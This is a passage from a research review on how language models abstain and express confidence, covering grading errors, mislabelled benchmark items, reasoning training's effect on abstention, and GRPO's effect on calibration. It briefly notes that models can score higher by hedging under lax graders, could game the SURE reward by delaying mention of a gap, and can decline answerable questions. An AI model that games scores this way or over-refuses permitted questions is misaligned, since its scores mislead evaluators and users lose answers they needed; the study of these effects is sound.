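However, a reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet reweighting its results to 50% accuracy would give it an ECE of 0.30. Reweighting removes the benefit of accuracy, but it can also penalise a model whose high confidence is justified. Yang and colleagues recommend reading the three corrections together. Reporting AUROC also helps, as it does not reward higher accuracy if a model's confidence never varies.

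### Deciding what counts as an abstention

All these measures assume that somebody has graded the replies correctly. Sadi and colleagues gave five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people graded the replies and agreed on correctness for 92.5% of those they both graded. This high agreement hid a shared mistake, because both had marked requests for the missing detail as wrong answers, against their own rules. A later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, all but four of the abstentions in the final data. Before the correction, the models seemed never to ask for clarification. The corrected data showed that they had asked or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions.

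Most studies use another language model as the judge, and the quality of these judges varies widely. In *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, the judge matched the human verdict on abstention in only 45 of 80 cases. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that take actions, the judge at first missed cases where a model blocked the problematic step but completed the safe ones. After the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, its verdicts differed from human verdicts on only 4 of 200 replies.

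Hedged answers are especially hard to grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most judges mark answers down for expressing doubt, even when the doubt does not change whether the answer is correct. A model that learned to express more doubt could therefore score lower on accuracy without giving more wrong answers. When Moon graded one reasoning model in two ways, a judge that read the whole reply counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

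LLM judges also disagree about which answers are hallucinated. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges examined the same 200 answers from a small model acting as a dental hygiene coach. One judge flagged 3.5% as hallucinated and another flagged 21.5%. Without expert labels, nobody can tell which was closer to the true rate. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but even a fairly good judge like this can mislead a comparison of a model before and after training if training changes the model's phrasing and the judge's errors depend on phrasing.

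*AA-Omniscience* also has a category for partially correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. Partial answers neither add to nor subtract from the net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate. If the grader reclassified 10 of A's 40 errors as partial, A's net score would rise from 20 to 30 and its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 75%.

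The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) count "100k" as wrong when the answer is about 120,000, but count "around 100k" as not attempted, so adding "around" turns an error into an abstention. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) fixed some of these grading problems by setting an accepted range for each numerical answer and giving no credit for a list of guesses. Without such rules, hedging can raise a system's score. *ABISS* (2026) tests systems that turn questions into database queries, and its main measure accepts extra columns in the result. In one category of ambiguous questions, 29.9% of the answers counted as correct were hedges.

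### Questions with the wrong label

A model can also lose marks for a sensible decision if the benchmark's label is wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, checked the labels in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets, by looking for questions where four models all made the same decision about whether to answer and the label was the opposite. In two of the datasets, this happened on about a third of the questions.

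One of the two consists of moral dilemmas. Abstaining is labeled correct, but the prompt allows only "A" or "B" and forbids replies that begin "I cannot". The other consists of medical questions that are meant to be unanswerable because all but the first sentence of the patient's history has been deleted. One of these questions asks which operation removes the entire breast and lists mastectomy as an option. It can be answered without the history, but abstaining is still labeled correct.

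When Li and colleagues removed both datasets, F1 rose by 3 to 9 points for five versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. Part of that rise is automatic, because they removed the questions where their four models disagreed most with the labels. All four had also been trained with the researchers' own method, so their agreement is weaker evidence against the labels than agreement among unrelated models would be. Even so, it is hard to defend labelling the examples as unanswerable.

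Conversely, 14 of the supposedly complete questions in Sadi and colleagues' test referred to answer options that the prompt did not show.

### Prompts and ways of asking for confidence

Changing a prompt's wording can affect how often a model abstains more than changing the stakes does. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models an open rubric, which told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Other wordings of the 75% rule gave rates from 9% to 35%. A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the risk.

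The choice of prompt can determine whether a test shows a trade-off between accuracy and abstention. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B before and after a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, which raised its average mathematics accuracy from 46.6% to 67.2%. Its abstention recall fell from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt invited it to abstain, but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% when the prompt did not mention abstention.

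Results also depend on the source of the confidence value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Unprompted hedging is a weak signal of error. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers, and hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56.

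Moon measured how much a model's score depends on correctly interpreting the probability it assigns to its own answers being true. An outside rule kept only answers with a probability above 75%. Constant abstention earned 0.75. With the raw probabilities, the models scored 0.650, worse than abstaining every time. After recalibration on the same questions, they scored about 0.762, slightly better than abstaining.

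### Unfinished reasoning and repeated runs

Reasoning models write long replies, and most tests limit the number of tokens. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) set limits of up to 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished replies as wrong. At the highest limit, the reasoning model Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On competition mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the most accurate of the four models at 71%, but on the problems that all four finished, Qwen-3 was the most accurate at 86.7%.

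Counting only finished replies introduces a different bias, because models tend to finish the easier problems. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), with a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics, accuracy was 99.0% on finished replies and 31.8% on unfinished ones. The same problem can undermine research on confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which repeated an earlier study of when to trust a model's reasoning, found that the original 512-token limit cut off 45% of replies to competition problems. Very high limits do not remove the imbalance. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off 7–11% of reasoning models' replies to harder competition problems, compared with 0.3–7% for other models.

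Researchers also disagree about how to count unfinished replies. Sadi and colleagues counted the four replies that hit the limit without any text as abstentions, while *Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026) passes empty replies to the judge like any others. Counting them as abstentions makes a model that reasons for too long look cautious.

A stable average score can also hide unstable answers. When Jackson and colleagues ran their 6,000 questions ten times on a sample of models, the net scores had standard deviations of at most half a point, but individual answers can still change between runs and cancel out. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, puts easy questions to a model many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right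 every time on 92.4% of them, whereas the top twelve models were right at least once on 99.3% to 100%.

Commercial chatbots' answers can also change over weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but a few were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

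### What a study needs to report

To show that reasoning training reduces reliability, researchers need to test the same model immediately before and after that training, with the same questions, prompts, token limits and judge. Moon's comparison of training stages shows why this helps, although it covers preference training, not RLVR. In four open model families, preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. After Moon rescaled each model's confidence with a single number, calibration error was within about 0.015 of its earlier level, and AUROC had hardly moved. ECE alone would have made the loss look much more serious, because the training had inflated the models' confidence without making it much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

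The study also needs the whole risk–coverage curve for both versions of the model. If the curves coincide but the model's position on them has moved, training has changed how readily the model answers, and a different instruction or threshold may undo the change. If the new curve is higher, the model makes more errors at the same coverage, and changing the threshold cannot restore the old error rate at that coverage. If the curves cross, which version is better depends on how much coverage the user needs.

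The last requirement is a measure of over-abstention. This can be obtained by forcing the model to guess or, in a test of unanswerable questions, by including answerable ones for comparison. Forced guesses are an imperfect measure because a model may change its answer when the prompt changes. Moon compared the models' own abstentions with an equal number chosen by their self-assessed probabilities. The models' own abstentions lost more correct answers, but the difference ranged from 1 to 15 per hundred abstentions, depending on how the analysis treated changed answers.

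Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports they examined on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They want every leaderboard to add a calibration column. A column of ECE values would be easy to add, but it would give the more accurate model a better score even if neither model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Publishing the grade and confidence for each answer would be more useful, because other researchers could then draw the curves and correct bad labels. Such checks are difficult with *AbstentionBench*, because its creators released F1, precision and recall but not the verdict on each reply, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark.

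## Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

The broadest test of this question is *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta released in 2025. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Still others leave out essential information, such as a question about when "we" last missed a college tournament that doesn't name the team.

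To cover more mathematics and science, the researchers adapted three standard tests: GSM8K, the mathematics questions in MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They picked questions that gave background before the final sentence, kept the originals and made copies with the background deleted. In one copy, the only text left is the question of how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, followed by four speeds to choose from. The ladder's length and the speed of its foot are both missing.

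The best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, each with the model it was built from.

| Pair | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |

The 24% figure is the average of a 28-point fall and a 20-point fall. In relative terms, the models correctly abstained about a third less often than they did at the start.

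Neither reasoning model went through RLVR itself. Both learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, which the full R1 generated for DeepSeek R1 Distill. Their drop in abstention therefore resembles that of the models Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on reference answers, which stopped abstaining without any reward for guessing.

The test procedure may have contributed to the fall in abstention. The researchers let each reasoning model think for up to 4,000 tokens and then forced a final answer. For s1.1, they did this by inserting the words "Final Answer:". They did not force an answer from Qwen 2.5. On the ladder problem, s1.1 repeatedly wrote that the length was missing, tried 5 metres and 6 metres, and began working backwards from the options. After the inserted words, it chose 6√2 metres per second.

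Other researchers have found similar losses. Fan, Li and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems (*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, 2025). Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 44% of them and s1.1 on 16%. But on 58 competition problems with a missing premise, both models abstained on 15.4%. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered.

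### Which stage of training lowers abstention?

The developers of Tülu 3 published the model as it stood after each stage of training, so *AbstentionBench* could test the stages separately.

| Tülu 3 after | 8B: unanswerable questions declined | 70B: unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Preference training | 53% | 67% |
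| RLVR | 51% | 66% |

RLVR lowered average abstention by one or two points, far less than preference training had raised it. But Tülu 3's RLVR stage used far fewer prompts than its earlier stages, and more RLVR could lower abstention further. The averages also don't show that the 8B model's abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. Some of the gains elsewhere may be overstated, since Tülu 3's training data included examples from one of the 20 datasets.

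Abstention fell much further in DeepSeek-R1, which had heavier reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites a sharp drop in abstentions from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, and R1 was only modestly accurate on the questions that it attempted and V3 did not. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

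In the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, training cut one model's abstention on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%, a loss they call the "hallucination tax". On a harder set, made by altering competition problems, none of their four trained models abstained more than 2% of the time. Together with the Tülu 3 result, this suggests that RLVR on answerable problems reduces abstention by an amount that varies greatly with the training and the test.

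### How many unanswerable problems does training need?

Shi and colleagues reversed most of the loss by replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these from competition problems by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found 87% of the rewrites sound, so the method worked despite some faulty problems.

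Replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect, and the right share depended on the model. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to abstain on unanswerable mathematics at 10%, but at 30% it abstained about 90% of the time on average across the unanswerable tests. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

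Even at 10%, three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, though that test has only 40 problems. Most other losses were 5 points or less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions did not harm its performance on other tasks, so the losses probably depend on the data mix and the reward.

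### Do models miss the gap, or notice it and answer anyway?

A model that has missed the gap needs to get better at finding it. One that has noticed the gap and still answers needs to act on what it has found. To tell these failures apart, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to judge the reasoning separately from the final answer. Their questions came from altered mathematics problems and parts of *AbstentionBench*, including its medical questions. For every 100 unanswerable questions, the results were:

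| Model | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

Both failures were common. When the models did notice that something was missing, they still answered about 60% of the time. In the table, every abstention is counted as a result of noticing the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

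How often models fail to notice that a question is unanswerable varies between studies. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that Qwen3-4B identified the problem in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions. It still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of the questions where it had identified the problem.

Reasoning models acknowledge uncertainty in 25–85% of responses, compared with 4–28% for other models, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers seven model families. But an expression of doubt is weak evidence that a model has found a real reason to abstain. When *AbstentionBench* let its judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, the judge found more correct abstentions but also more false ones, because the models voiced doubts about answerable questions too.

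*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for stronger evidence by interrupting the reasoning. The researchers gave five models 1,000 of Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Some failures were confident answers based on invented facts. In others, the model reasoned in circles until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers interrupted these circular replies at the word "wait" and asked for an answer, the models abstained correctly more than half the time. The models abstained correctly less often when interrupted on the way to an invented answer.

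The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but the prompt made this easier by telling them the question was unanswerable and asking them to explain why.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could separate answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. The probes might have been detecting what the model had just written about missing information, so their accuracy does not prove that the model represented whether a problem was answerable separately from the text it wrote.

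Studies of instruction-tuned models give better evidence for an internal signal, because they test for it before the model writes anything. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) examined impossible mathematics and code questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones. Shifting the activations along this direction raised or lowered the models' likelihood of pointing out the problem, while shifting them in random directions did not. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, so safety training may do little to help a model decline an impossible question.

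*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives a possible reason why such a signal fails to change the answer. In every model tested, the components that favour answering act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to outweigh them. Because these were instruction-tuned models, reasoning training cannot be the only reason models answer when they have such a signal.

### Getting a model to act on what it notices

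Reminding models to watch for missing information makes them abstain more often, as expected if they can already detect it. *AbstentionBench* tested a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. Gu and colleagues told models to check for missing information before answering, which raised abstention from 18.6% to 52.7% in the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% in Qwen3. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points in each.

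Li and Gu built the effect of such a prompt into the model itself, using a single problem. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the opening rate. At each of ten updates, the model writes 32 responses without any reminder. A frozen copy of the same model, whose prompt says to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise to abstain, then assigns its own probabilities to each next token. Training reduces the difference between the two:

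loss = average over tokens of Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the prompted copy. The loss is large when the model favours a token that the prompted copy considers unlikely, such as the start of an invented opening rate. No correct answer or label is needed. On 744 test questions, which included history and science as well as mathematics, Qwen3-4B performed as follows:

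| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Abstention prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

After training on the payphone problem, the model answered 4.5% of the questions in which it had noticed missing information, down from 42.7%. Probes fitted to the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, with an average AUROC of about 0.96. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model used this internal signal without changing the signal itself. The effect depended on the information missing from the problem. When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the opening rate and trained on that version,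 abstention stayed at 45.8%.

The one-example model also became more cautious on answerable questions, declining 3.2% of them, compared with 0.6% under the prompt, and solving fewer. Just over half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours caution. If fewer than about 22% had been unanswerable, the prompt alone would have produced more acceptable responses.

The choice of example also mattered. Of six other unanswerable problems Li and Gu tried, four worked fairly well and two had almost no effect. With Qwen3-1.7B, the payphone problem raised abstention only to 64.1%, less than the prompt did. The method also requires a model that already responds to an abstention prompt, and Li and Gu tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

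Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to first check the information and write either "answerable" or "unanswerable". After writing "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain. It first learns to imitate 1,091 examples of this format, then undergoes GRPO with rewards for using the format, following its own verdict and handling the question correctly. Abstention rose to 88.5% in the DeepSeek model and 72.4% in Qwen3, and over 99% of detected gaps in the information led to abstention.

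That last figure is partly built into the method, because the format doesn't let a model continue after writing "unanswerable". Detection is a better test. The DeepSeek model detected 88.7% of the gaps, up from 45.3%, but Qwen3 detected 72.9%, almost the same as with a prompt. Most of Qwen3's remaining errors were therefore gaps it had missed. Both models also began to decline some answerable questions (7.6% and 5.3%), and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 5 and 4 points.

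### Does longer reasoning reduce abstention?

Reasoning models tend to write more when a question has no answer. In tests by Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on complete GSM8K problems and 3,246 on problems with a number missing. Asked "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2. The non-reasoning models wrote about the same amount for both kinds of GSM8K problem. The extra length could result from the difficulty, so experiments that change length directly are more useful.

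*AbstentionBench* limited s1.1's reasoning to 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens before forcing an answer. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, while abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on the science questions and the MMLU mathematics questions. On the easier word problems, it often stopped before 512 tokens, so the limit made little difference. Some abstentions at low limits may have occurred because the reasoning was cut off, rather than because it had identified the missing information.

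OpenAI's o1 did not follow this pattern. It has a setting for reasoning effort, though OpenAI does not disclose how the setting works. On the altered GPQA questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, the setting changed the rate by no more than 3 percentage points.

Stopping reasoning early can raise abstention, but it may also cut off useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested Dynasor-CoT, which ends reasoning early to save computation. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's abstention from 21% to 56%, but accuracy on answerable problems fell from 70% to 63%. Their own method intervenes only when a probe indicates that the problem is unanswerable, and then encourages the model to abstain. It did better than Dynasor-CoT on both measures, with 74% abstention and 67% accuracy.

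Tsvilodub and colleagues put this idea into a training reward. They found that reasoning models typically identify missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so much of the rest may be redundant. People seem to waste less effort: the 83 participants in their online experiment took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The reward, called SURE, is

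reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence to identify missing information. Suppose a model spots the gap in its fifth sentence, continues to its twentieth and then abstains. Its reward is 0.625. If it had stopped after the sixth sentence, the reward would have been about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models generally did not do this.

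The researchers also trained models with two simpler rewards to test whether shorter reasoning caused the improvement. They used the same questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable.

| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 tokens | |
| Correct response only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | −3 points |
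| Correct response, with a penalty for length | 243 tokens | −9 points |

All three rewards increased abstention. The reward for correct responses alone did so while barely shortening the reasoning, so a model can reason at length and still abstain. Most of the increase probably came from the unanswerable questions in the training data and the points given for declining them. SURE's clearer advantage is efficiency. It halved the length of the reasoning with little additional loss of accuracy, whereas the blunt length penalty made the models worse at solving problems.

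### Newer models and contrary results

Reasoning models do not always abstain less than non-reasoning models. In Fan and colleagues' test on incomplete GSM8K problems, o1 abstained 55.7% of the time, slightly more than any of the five non-reasoning models, although R1 abstained only 16.5% of the time. On *AbstentionBench*, o1 averaged 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. OpenAI has not published o1's training data or rewards, so nobody outside the company can say what kept it from abstaining less. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-14B, described earlier, the direction of the difference depended on whether the prompt invited abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

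*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested 27 newer models on questions about the video game Minecraft, 300 of which concern features added after a cut-off date. It tested the models with and without passages from an older version of the game's wiki. Thirteen of the models let users switch reasoning on or off, so the effect of reasoning can be studied without any difference in training. Without the passages, switching reasoning on significantly reduced abstention in eight of the thirteen, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased it in none. With the passages, the effect varied by model.

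Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the feature existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. The armour gives 4 points, but it was added after the wiki's cut-off date. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure because the model had no evidence that the item did not exist. Their finding about reasoning changed when they counted denials as abstentions. The *AbstentionBench* judge counts a reply that challenges a question's premise as an abstention, so the two tests could score the same reply in opposite ways.

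## Does reasoning training make a model's confidence less accurate?

Large pretrained language models are often fairly well calibrated, but later training can make their calibration worse. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. Preference training made the match worse, but the researchers largely restored it by adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was very well calibrated on a subset of MMLU questions after pretraining, but much worse calibrated after post-training.

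None of those models had reasoning training, and results for models that have had it are mixed. GRPO can make token probabilities less informative as a measure of confidence, but reasoning models' stated confidence is often more accurate than that of the models they were trained from.

### Why pretraining calibrates a model

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretrained models are calibrated because pretraining should remove any error in confidence that is easy to correct. Suppose that a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from those answers, and pretraining favours anything that improves prediction. This argument does not cover reinforcement learning, which maximises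 reward instead of predicting text. It also requires the model to be able to estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end at each answer. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when it needs a long calculation.

The researchers tested models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration much less than the preference training that followed it.

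Even pretrained models were less well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On the school math problems in GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet many individual samples disagreed with it. RLVR can instead increase agreement between samples. The model that Puri and colleagues trained with a binary reward gave the same answer in most samples, although it was usually wrong.

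### How confidence changes during GRPO

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities while training two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, with GRPO on 20,000 problems. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens it writes. For each question, they paired correct responses with wrong ones and counted how often the correct response had the lower perplexity. This is AUROC calculated within each question, so being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones doesn't raise a model's score.

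This measure fell steadily during training while accuracy rose. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the finished 7B model scored 0.54 on the measure, barely better than chance.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the advantage, which depends only on reward. If a group contains two wrong responses, one confident and one hesitant, GRPO gives both the same negative advantage. They show that, for a given set of sampled responses, the update works to increase the sum, over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response, of

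gap = average log-probability per token of the correct response − the same average for the wrong one

A positive gap means the model was more confident in the correct response. But the sum of the gaps can grow without any pair changing order. Suppose three pairs have gaps of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 0.5. Widening the first gap to +1.4 triples the sum, but the model is still more confident in the incorrect response in the third pair.

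The proof shows that GRPO may fail to improve the ranking, but not that it must damage it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decline they observed occurs because GRPO overfits easy examples and sharpens the model's probabilities overall, so perplexity falls for correct and wrong responses alike.

### Making the update depend on confidence

Their remedy, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), gives each pair a loss that levels off once the order is right:

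loss = log(1 + e^(−gap/τ))

The constant τ sets how quickly it levels off. A pair's weight in the update is then proportional to 1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)). At τ = 0.5, the value for the 7B model, a pair with a gap of −0.5 has a weight of 0.73 and one with a gap of +1 has a weight of 0.12. A correct response's advantage is the sum of its weights against all the wrong responses in the group, so hesitant correct responses and confident wrong ones now produce the largest changes.

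CAPO also discards correct responses that have very high perplexity under the original model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that have very low perplexity, which may contain good reasoning with a single slip. Without this filter, accuracy stalled early or fell. Adding the filter to ordinary GRPO did not improve the ranking, so the new loss was necessary. However, the filter may discard some confident errors, the ones users would most want training to remove.

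| | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, CAPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC within questions, AIME 2025 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 20.3% | 25.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% |

For the vote, the model answered each problem 16 times, and the answer with the highest total confidence won. The two AIME sets together have only 60 problems, so the 7B model's five-point gain is three problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of CAPO's single responses was similar to GRPO's or better. CAPO was also more accurate than GRPO at the same coverage when the models withheld their least confident answers.

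These results show that GRPO's damage to the ranking can be avoided with little loss of accuracy, at least in mathematics. CAPO trains the same token probabilities that the test measures, so the results do not establish that it would improve the confidence a model states to a user.

### Forecasts of chance events

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a different flaw in GRPO when models forecast events that depend partly on chance. The model states a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability earns the highest average reward. Training with GRPO nevertheless led models to make extreme forecasts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

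To see why, take an event with a 70% chance of happening and a group of just two forecasts, 70% and 90%:

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of 90%, without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

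The forecast of 90% gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it does not, so without division by the standard deviation, the update discourages it. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so division turns the small gain and the large loss into +1 and −1. The direction of the update then depends on which outcome is more frequent. By the same arithmetic, the update favors a forecast of 99% over one of 90%.

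The distortion is slight in large groups with widely spread forecasts. It appears as the forecasts cluster around the true probability and grows as they become more extreme, so the error reinforces itself.

Bereket and Leskovec first simulated 20 categories of event, each with its own probability. GRPO drove the forecast in every category to 1% or 99%, giving a calibration error (ECE) of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to forecast whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which do not use the division, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

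The problem would not have shown up in accuracy, because the versions of Qwen3-4B were each right on 67% or 68% of the questions when the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a yes. The size of the error depends partly on when they stopped training. GRPO's score on the validation questions began to fall early, but they tested it at the same late point as the other algorithms to see where it would settle. A developer who kept the version with the best validation score would have seen a smaller error.

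This flaw cannot explain the decline in the mathematics models, because Wang and colleagues had already removed the division. Nor does it carry over directly to ordinary RLVR, where the reward is 1 or 0 and does not depend on any stated probability. There, dividing a whole group's advantages by one number changes how much a question counts, but not which of its responses the update reinforces. The flaw matters when training rewards the confidence itself. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that a reward based on the Brier score would distort the advantages in the same way, though they did not train a model with it.

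### Before, during and after the reasoning

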